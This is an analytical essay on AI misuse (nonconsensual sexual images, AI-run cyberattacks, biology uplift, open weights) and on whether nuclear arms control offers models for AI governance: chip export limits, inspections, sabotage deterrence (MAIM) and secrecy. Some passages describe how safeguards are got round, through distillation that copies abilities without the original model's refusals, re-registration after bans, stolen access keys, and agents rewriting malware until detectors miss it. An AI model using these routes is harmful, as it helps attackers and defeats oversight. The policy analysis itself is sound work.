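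Sexual images made without consent are a clearer case of AI helping people do harm, because a convincing fake used to take skill and hours of work. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Around 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The group could not establish how many of the three million showed real people who had not agreed.

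UNICEF reported in February 2026, based on surveys in 11 countries, that at least 1.2 million children had said somebody turned their pictures into sexually explicit fakes within the past year. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, identified 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Better detection may explain some of that increase but hardly all of it. The harm to the person in an image may not be recoverable, because nobody can be sure of removing every copy, whereas a defrauded customer may get a refund.

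### What attackers would have managed anyway

AI can do a large share of the work in an attack without giving the attacker much uplift. Accounting software does nearly all of an accountant's arithmetic, but most of its users could have added up the figures without it. Anthropic acknowledges that none of the cyber operations it described depended on a wholly new technique. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched software and deceptive emails, as earlier attackers had. In several of the worst break-ins, a person directed every step.

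AI has reduced the labour an attack needs. Suppose that a gang of five could once attack ten organisations a year, or two per member, and that one person with AI can now attack forty. Output per person has risen twentyfold, even if no single attack is more sophisticated. Total harm may not rise as much, because there are a limited number of organisations worth robbing and buyers for stolen data. But attackers can now target small charities and local clinics that were previously not worth a skilled hacker's time.

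The gain is therefore largest for people who used to lack skill or helpers. Russian intelligence could already run a large espionage campaign before 2025, but a lone activist would have struggled to break into 14 organisations and build a search engine for the stolen data. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. High-risk users differed from low-risk ones in how well they organised AI agents into a complete operation, and no longer in technical skill. About two thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

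Losses from internet crime reported to the FBI rose by about a third in 2024 and by about a quarter in 2025. If AI had already transformed crime, losses ought to be growing faster than before, so the slowdown is a reason to doubt that AI was the main cause of the losses up to the end of 2025. This is weak evidence, because many victims never report a crime and most of the cases in Anthropic's latest report are from 2026.

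### Whether defenders gain as much

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI. It noted that AI had found 77 per cent of the software vulnerabilities in one competition. Finding vulnerabilities is equally useful for repairing a program and for breaking into it. Defenders have the advantage that they can search their own source code before they release a product, and AI companies can give them the strongest models first. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, although some users attacked companies with its weaker models.

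But after finding a flaw, a defender still has to repair it. In the same competition, the AI systems repaired only 61 per cent of the flaws. Somebody then has to check that the repair doesn't break anything, and thousands of customers have to install it. An attacker can still exploit the flaw against any customer who hasn't. Even if a model writes excellent repairs, hospitals and small businesses will be slow to benefit because they often run old software and have few technical staff.

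Speed also favours the attacker. Anthropic describes break-ins that took two or three hours. A company that reviews its security alerts once a day would catch only one in eight three-hour attacks while they were still under way. The Russian-linked group had agents that watched for security products recognising its malware, then rewrote the malware until they no longer did. This makes defences that rely on recognising known threats much less useful. A company can respond by letting its own AI agents shut down suspicious accounts immediately, though the Binance theft shows the risk of giving such agents too much power.

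AI companies are a new kind of defender because they can sometimes see an attack while the attackers are still planning it. Anthropic disrupted one network of about seventy fake news sites before it had much of an audience. But people can come back after a ban, as the operators of a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude did within days. Others used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so they paid nothing and their activity looked like the customers' own.

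Defenders are in a weaker position in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can often repair a program quickly, in an afternoon if it has to, but a new vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture, and it has to reach people who may not want it. AI could shorten development much more easily than the other steps. That makes prevention more important in biology than in cybersecurity.

### Falling costs and open weights

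Restricting the strongest models protects people only until a cheaper model can do the same things. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. Some prices have fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

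The price of AI matters most where computing is the main expense. A fraudster who talks to thousands of people at once pays for every message, and a hacker may pay for agents that run for days. The cost of asking questions was never the obstacle for someone trying to make a biological weapon. If laboratory skill holds novices back, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests, cutting the price of answers to a thousandth won't help them much.

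Open weights remove a different obstacle, a company's ability to refuse a request or ban an account. Reflection tested Beam and 12 other open-weight models on practical questions about work with dangerous human pathogens. All 13 beat the benchmark's reference score for human experts of 31 per cent, and Beam scored highest, at 61 per cent. Beam refused about 65 per cent of a separate set of high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse, but ten of the 13 models refused fewer than 36 per cent.

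Reflection argues that publishing Beam adds little risk because similar models are already available. That is probably true, but only because other companies published theirs first, and the next company will be able to use Beam to make the same argument. To prevent this, a regulator would have to limit the capabilities of open models regardless of what competing models can already do.

Dangerous abilities spread faster through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba, which publishes many of its models' weights. Anthropic's research found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either subject, and that the original model's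 safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has commercial reasons to want distillation stopped. But if the finding is right, a company cannot prevent others from copying a dangerous ability merely by having its model refuse dangerous questions.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Defenders who get early access to the closed models can use those months to look for flaws in widely used software before most attackers have a tool as good. That is enough time for a large software company to repair its main products, but not for every hospital to install the repairs or for a government to build the capacity for rapid vaccine production.

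## The case for comparing AI with nuclear weapons

Governments have spent eighty years trying to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and people who worry about AI often draw on that experience in two ways. Some make the moral point that a technology can deserve great care even if it has no will of its own and could not end humanity. Others treat the treaties, inspectors and threats of the nuclear age as models for AI policy. The moral point holds even if the two technologies have very little in common, but a borrowed policy works only if AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects the policy relies on.

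### Dangerous without goals or extinction

In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out, but neither exploded. An engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The next year President Kennedy ordered locks, known as permissive action links, for the American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe. The locks prevent anyone without the right code, such as a thief, a rogue officer or an ally's soldiers, from arming a weapon.

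The switch guarded against an accident, and the locks guard against misuse. Nobody called either one unnecessary on the grounds that a bomb has no goals and can't go rogue, or that humanity would have survived the loss of part of North Carolina. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima killed somewhere between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. That is within the range Bostrom and Ćirković left undecided, so it isn't clearly a global catastrophe even by their definition.

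In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, describes how he and two colleagues studied whether an AI system that wanted to kill everyone could do so. They concluded that launching all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads held by nine countries would probably not kill everyone. People live too far apart, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Engineered pathogens and very powerful greenhouse gases seemed more plausible, though immensely difficult. Vermeer still recommends AI safety research, even to people who reject the extinction argument, because the same work reduces lesser harms that are more certain to occur.

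His judgement about nuclear war could be wrong, since nobody has observed a nuclear winter. But the moral argument doesn't depend on that judgement, and people who have no opinion about nuclear winter still want every warhead to have a lock.

Nuclear weapons are a counterexample to the claim that a technology's safety can wait if it has no goals and won't kill everyone. Harmless technologies also lack goals, so the comparison doesn't show that AI could do harm on a similar scale. Showing that requires evidence about AI itself. Someone who puts extinction first could also reply that nuclear weapons matter mainly because a war might lead to a collapse from which humanity never recovers. That position is consistent, but a large AI disaster could also start a war or cause a collapse, so the reply gives no reason to treat the two technologies differently.

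### Nuclear weapons that anyone could make

Building a nuclear weapon requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery.

In Bostrom's alternative history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that nuclear weapons can be made from common materials such as glass and batteries. He tries to keep this secret, but as physics advances, any inventive student can work it out. The government could close physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason and tell others. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but it would never find them all. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would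 destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, survivors live with informers, police raids and constant surveillance. In his pessimistic version, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The real world came closer to having easily made nuclear weapons than it may seem. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only around $50,000 if bought as electricity. He also recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed a crude weapon would be simple to make for anyone who already had the nuclear material. If Taylor was right, cities are safe largely because that material is hard to get.

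Bostrom calls the world vulnerable if, at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless policing and global governance become far stronger. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He deliberately set this threshold below extinction because people would reasonably accept drastic measures to prevent much smaller disasters. He suggests that even opponents of surveillance would presumably want more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. This contrasts with his earlier remark that the collapse of global civilisation might be "a small misstep for mankind".

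A weaker weapon can do as much harm as a stronger one if more people can make it. Suppose that 100 million people could each make a bomb that kills 100,000 people, and that one in a million of them did so each year. Those 100 bombs would kill ten million people a year. A pathogen that kills a billion people would cause the same number of deaths a year on average if only 10,000 people could make it and one in a million of them did so each year. Bostrom gives a similar comparison. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few more years.

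In this comparison, an AI model would be more like the physics lesson than the bomb, because it could reveal what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin. That would make the world vulnerable only if such a recipe exists. Bostrom leaves open whether one does, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy mass destruction, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

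For the comparison to hold, AI would also have to remove the last obstacle to making a weapon. Taylor's knowledge was of little use to a terrorist without plutonium, and in the laboratory trial of mid-2025, AI didn't clearly help novices complete the core tasks. But biology may have no equivalent of plutonium, since laboratories worldwide use the same equipment for harmless work. It is easier to accept that somebody would want to use such a weapon, because Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Finally, defences would have to fall behind attacks. There is hardly any defence against a nuclear explosion in a city, whereas AI can also help defenders find software flaws and design vaccines.

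The first two assumptions are the doubtful ones, so the thought experiment serves only as a warning about what happens when scarcity disappears. Some of the precautions are cheap enough to be worth taking anyway. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not each need a synthesis machine. This would cost far less than watching everybody, and it would help even if no easy method of causing devastation exists.

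### What researchers borrow from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. They deal with four problems: the early years of a transformative technology, security and rivalry between states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and stability, shows which policies are likely to fail, and widens the range of policies people will consider.

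She is right that people can learn from a comparison that breaks down. But she included only works that drew on a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so researchers who tried the comparison and gave up on it are probably missing. A wider range of policies also isn't always an improvement, since nuclear history has inspired proposals for bombing data centres as well as for sharing the benefits of AI.

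The least dramatic lessons, from the safety and liability rules for nuclear power, may be the easiest to apply. Modern safety rules require a nuclear plant's operator to show that certain risks are below a fixed level, and some of the works in Hatz's review propose the same duty for AI developers. Nuclear liability law often makes the operator responsible for an accident, limits what it has to pay, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. In the case of the regional blackout, a similar rule would mean that victims didn't have to prove how much of the damage the model caused.

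### Limiting chips as states limit uranium

Many states now know how to build a nuclear bomb, but few can produce the fissile material for one. The argument for controlling AI chips is similar. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. A government that controls chip sales can therefore influence who trains these models without inspecting anyone's software.

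Nuclear inspectors look for a fixed quantity of material, which Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, gives as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Kamel points out that any equivalent figure for computing would keep changing as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 within five years to cover the same ability, and would then apply to many more companies. The limit also wouldn't stop people from running a finished model whose weights had been published or stolen, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

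Chips, unlike uranium, can also be used remotely from another continent. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to chips overseas.

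That would be a substantial delay, but a laboratory without enough chips can still build a weaker model, or the same model later, whereas a state without enough plutonium cannot build a bomb. Chip controls are therefore better suited to gaining time for defences than to permanently denying a rival an ability. Whether the delay justifies the diplomatic damage depends on whether anyone uses it to build those defences.

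### Sending inspectors

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI. States under the agency's safeguards declare their nuclear material, and its inspectors check these declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. An agency for AI could have states declare their large data centres. Its inspectors could count the chips and, with the right monitoring equipment, check roughly what they had been used for.

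Most of the works Hatz reviews on this subject stress the difficulties. Software is harder to find than uranium, AI changes faster than international bodies can respond, and private companies do most of the development. The IAEA itself has had trouble with enforcement. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Hatz treats Mauricio Baker's study of arms control as a counterpoint. Baker thinks states could reduce the problem to a size that nuclear inspectors have handled successfully. They would have to concentrate on chips and develop the technical methods before they needed them.

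In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disagreements about where the boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. She is answering critics of the model who say that nuclear technology has a clear boundary and AI does not. She also finds that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 to share civilian technology and limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear technology seem legitimate and to shape the new world order. An AI executive who calls for an international agency may have equally mixed motives, and the agency could still be worth having. Timing is a bigger worry, because the IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima and few people expect to have that long with AI.

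### The Baruch Plan and the later bargain

The United States had begun with a much more radical idea. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by a government committee in 1946, proposed that an international authority control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

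Hatz reports several explanations for the failure, including the start of the Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the works she reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will see an AI agreement as unfair if it preserves one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe draw a more hopeful lesson. For a few years after the bomb appeared, powerful people seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive, so a comparable shock might briefly make an ambitious AI agreement possible.

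In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and countries with them promised to share the peaceful benefits of the technology. Boudreaux and colleagues think this bargain became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. Kamel proposes a similar exchange for AI, with limits on computing and chip exports in return for transparency and a plan to share the benefits. "Chips for Peace", another proposal in Hatz's review, would have member states regulate their own frontier developers, share AI's benefits widely and together restrict chip sales to countries that stay outside.

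Sharing the benefits of AI is harder to arrange than sharing electricity from reactors was. A model that can design a medicine may also be able to design a poison, so giving other countries the model could also help them make poisons. A supplier could instead keep the weights and let other countries use the model through a monitored service. But those countries would then depend on a foreign company that could cut them off. Many states without nuclear weapons have resented this kind of inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

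The United States and China are a long way from such a bargain. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

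The new chip rule took effect in the same month. Beijing could see a US request for shared restraint as much like the Baruch Plan, because the US is also limiting China's access to computing. Supporters of the rule can answer that the nuclear treaty also needed suppliers who refused to sell, and that China has more reason to negotiate if it can't get the chips anyway. Asking for restraint is compatible with the chip controls only if Washington is prepared to relax them in return for something, which it has not publicly offered to do.

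An earlier summit, in September, had a more modest result that may prove more useful. Axios reported that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither had to admit inspectors or give anything up to use it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

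In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a scheme that requires much less trust. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. In both cases, other states would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every government expected this, none would race for superintelligence. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

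MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. This depended on both sides having weapons that would survive a first strike. Bostrom notes that American war plans were much more inclined towards striking first in a crisis before the mid-1960s, when both sides had reasonably secure weapons. Submarines helped to stabilise the situation because no attacker could expect to find them all. MAIM would instead require each side's AI projects to stay exposed to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

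Wildeford and Delaney compare the two kinds of deterrence point by point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to them and to other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The table summarises the main points of dispute.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear attack | Race to superintelligence | Reply by Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | Nobody can mistake a missile launch | Progress comes in many small steps | Fully automated AI research can be the trigger, and an ambiguous threat can also deter |
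| Enough warning | States can see missiles coming | Rivals may not know what a model can do | The threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspection |
| A known attacker | The victim knows whom to strike back at | Attackers can disguise a cyberattack | A project's owner will fear sabotage whether or not it could identify the saboteur |
| A response that works | Retaliation would devastate the attacker | Developers can rebuild, move or hide their projects | Today's data centres and chip supply chains are easy to disrupt |

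Using automated AI research as the trigger is a serious weakness. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that this would be about the last possible moment to react, and that a model can become better at such research just because its developer trained it to write better software. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. But a government cannot make a credible threat without knowing what is happening inside a foreign laboratory. MIRI considers the argument about inspection circular, because the threat is supposed to produce that transparency in the first place.

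It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. A developer whose training run is sabotaged can resume from a saved copy. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons.

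Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, also argue that the threat of sabotage gives a government little reason to halt its AI project, since it loses much the same thing whether it halts the project or a rival destroys it. If sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten, a government that races still has a one in ten chance of an enormous prize, while one that stops has none. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing has greater drawbacks than this implies, since the government would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its hostile intentions. A rival could also threaten to attack targets unrelated to AI, which might deter more effectively but would bring the two countries closer to war. Wildeford and Delaney add that the saboteur might be the one who is deterred, since the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a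 sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest reply is that the danger comes from the race. They argue that governments that fear a rival's superintelligence will think about sabotage whether or not anyone has written a doctrine for it, and that agreed warnings and gradual steps would be safer than improvised attacks. They also deny that MAIM depends on the nuclear parallel, which they call a teaching aid, and say MAIM is closer to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This answers several objections in the table, but it gives up the most reassuring evidence, the long nuclear peace between the superpowers. If MAIM is a policy of preventive attack, that peace is no reason to expect it to be stable.

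Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough odds on the scheme, assuming that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down:

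0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney presents this 25 per cent as the chance that the scheme slows AI by at least six months. By his own definitions that chance is 42 per cent, because the delay has already happened at the second step. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. There is therefore about a 17 per cent chance that China seriously damages American AI projects and the United States refuses to back down. His numbers are guesses, but that risk should concern anyone who favours the scheme.

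MAIM would also make other dangers worse. Delaney suggests that a government that wanted MAIM to work should build data centres far from towns and military bases, so that a rival could destroy them with fewer deaths, and should stop short of the strictest computer security, so that rivals could see what was happening inside. But criminals could exploit the weaker security too. Protecting model weights from theft is one of the few measures that help against both malicious users and rogue systems, and MAIM gives governments a reason to weaken that protection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if governments protected their projects thoroughly anyway, rivals could threaten them only with missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

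The critics disagree about what to do instead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a regime of threatened sabotage could be stable if governments increased each side's ability to observe and disrupt the other. MIRI would move the trigger much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which rivals can observe more easily. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each kept gathering intelligence, stayed competitive and made its society more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, and want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes.

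Mazarr's proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. If he is wrong, countries may break a promise not to attack the first time they are seriously alarmed. Better protection for power grids and hospitals would still be useful against criminals and terrorists, whereas a failed bombing campaign against data centres would have no lasting benefit.

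### Secrecy, from fission to cryptography

In 1939, before there were any nuclear treaties or arsenals, Szilard tried to stop the bomb by asking physicists in several countries not to publish their work on chain reactions, but a group in Paris published anyway. The next year he and Enrico Fermi withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists chose heavy water, which was much harder to obtain, though historians disagree about how much the secrecy contributed to that decision. Katja Grace, whose study Hatz reviews, finds that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success.

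The wartime American bomb project was far more secretive, and Soviet spies still infiltrated it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war, and Bostrom writes that it would have needed only another year or two without the spies. Hatz reports that Toby Ord takes this as a warning to AI developers who plan to leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. If their secrets leaked as quickly, rivals would be close behind and the developers would have little time left for the research. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can also do harm, because it makes organisations worse at deliberating and destroys the trust that cooperation needs.

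The same dispute has reached cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

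The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Szilard's experience supports her, since the physicists in Paris were working on the same problem and did not need his results. Asking for secrecy can also spread the idea, as in Bostrom's story about easy bombs, where Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to stay silent without telling them why. Similarly, any foreign intelligence service that hears the agency wants a pause learns that there is probably something to find.

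But secrecy can do more good in cryptography than it could in nuclear physics. Engineers can use a short period of secrecy to replace a weak code with a stronger one, whereas a few years of secrecy about fission would not have let anyone make cities safe from it. Pausing the research would hinder these repairs, because the people looking for weaknesses are often the ones best able to design a replacement and check that it is secure. It would make more sense for the companies to tell the people who maintain the affected systems about an attack at once, withhold the details from the public until a fixed date, and continue the research.

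## The case against the nuclear comparison

Controls on nuclear weapons have worked, as far as they have, because of particular features of uranium, bombs and the governments that own them. Critics of the comparison argue that few of these features have a parallel in AI. In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities and ten differences between the two technologies and conclude that the differences matter more. Counting them can't settle whether the comparison holds, though, because a policy may depend on only one of the twenty.

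### One technology with many uses

Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's most important use in world politics is the bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) contrasts this with AI, which companies and governments can apply to almost anything. A restriction that makes sense for a weapon could do a lot of damage if applied to something most of the economy uses. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, said in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that AI is "not a specific widget", and that anyone looking for the AI equivalent of the bomb is missing the point.

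Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a clear boundary between civil and military uses. A country can run an ordinary reactor on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has pursued such arrangements with nearly fifty countries. The drug-design system that proposed nerve agents showed that AI has no such boundary.

Several historical cases support Röhrlich's reply that states had to negotiate this boundary. In 1974 India tested its first nuclear explosive, made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India described the test as a peaceful explosion. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make more reactor fuel, so even plutonium extraction has a civil use. Iran and its opponents argued for two decades about how far Iran could enrich uranium, because centrifuges that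 make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs.

But those negotiators could bargain over a measurable quantity. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and bomb material about 90 per cent, so a treaty can set a limit in between and inspectors can check it. There is no comparable percentage for a language model. The nearest equivalent is a test of what a model can do in one dangerous subject. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Derek Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, that the company had worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, to find out how much its models understood about nuclear technology and to avoid spreading knowledge of nuclear weapons. So a company and a government can agree on limits for one subject. This will be harder in biology, where much of the dangerous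 knowledge is also useful to doctors.

AI Frontiers also objects that a nuclear weapon has all-or-nothing value. Even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas a model a year behind the best one is just less useful. The article accepts that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but calls this unproven. If the article is right about today's AI, a country that falls slightly behind has little reason to threaten war over the gap. Denying a rival the best models would also achieve less than denying it a bomb, since the rival would still have useful military AI.

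### Copying, chips and distillation

Moving a nuclear programme to another country means moving reactors, centrifuges, fuel and scientists, which intelligence agencies tend to notice. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Klyman and Piliero point out that a developer can do very little to stop the spread of a model it has published.

Supporters of the comparison reply that governments can control chips instead. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues give four reasons in a 2024 paper on computing power, which Hatz cites. Large data centres are hard to hide because they contain thousands of chips and use a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, officials can count the chips, and very few companies make them. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced chips and TSMC of Taiwan dominates their manufacture, and TSMC depends on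 machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

AI Frontiers answers that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and that Chinese companies may eventually make equally good ones. These are reasons to expect chip controls to be evaded and to weaken over time, but the article accepts that the controls can give a country a temporary lead. Chip controls do less to stop people from copying models. Every new bomb needs more plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a thief can make a thousand copies of a stolen model for almost nothing, though running each copy still takes a computer.

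A model's abilities can also spread without theft through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the first model's answers. Early in 2026 a senior American official claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation and Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to train its forthcoming model, according to CSIS's *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon*. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web.

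A household that buys electricity from a nuclear power station learns nothing about making plutonium, but an AI company sells what a rival needs to imitate its product. The company also can't easily tell an imitator from an ordinary customer. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over three months, or about 1.6 million a day. If Alibaba had divided them among 25,000 accounts, each would have made about 66 a day, which is also plausible for a busy programmer.

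Chip controls achieve less if distillation explains most of China's progress, and accounts differ on whether it does. In November Reuters cited an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Moonshot's reported fear of losing access to overseas chips suggests that chips still matter a great deal. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. To slow the spread of AI capabilities through distillation, a government would have to make companies check who their customers are and how many answers they buy, which would mostly inconvenience honest customers.

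### What an inspector could find

Nuclear inspectors can detect tiny traces of plutonium or enriched uranium by wiping a surface in a suspicious building. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in a Chatham House article, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, that inspections like the IAEA's would not work for AI because it is essentially software and requires no such material.

Baker's answer is that inspectors should concentrate on chips. For that to work, engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets. Governments would also have to set up a partial inspection system early, with legal powers to complete it quickly once they had the political will.

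Nuclear inspectors didn't begin with good methods either. Afina and Lewis praise the IAEA's record except in Iraq, where the agency missed a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Largely because of that failure, the agency began routine environmental sampling in the 1990s, and many states later agreed to let inspectors into more places. For its first three decades, the agency made little use of the traces that Afina and Lewis regard as a basic advantage of nuclear inspection.

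Under Baker's approach, inspectors might discover a forbidden training run in a large data centre, but they wouldn't find a criminal running a downloaded model on a single server.

### Private companies and the missing Hiroshima

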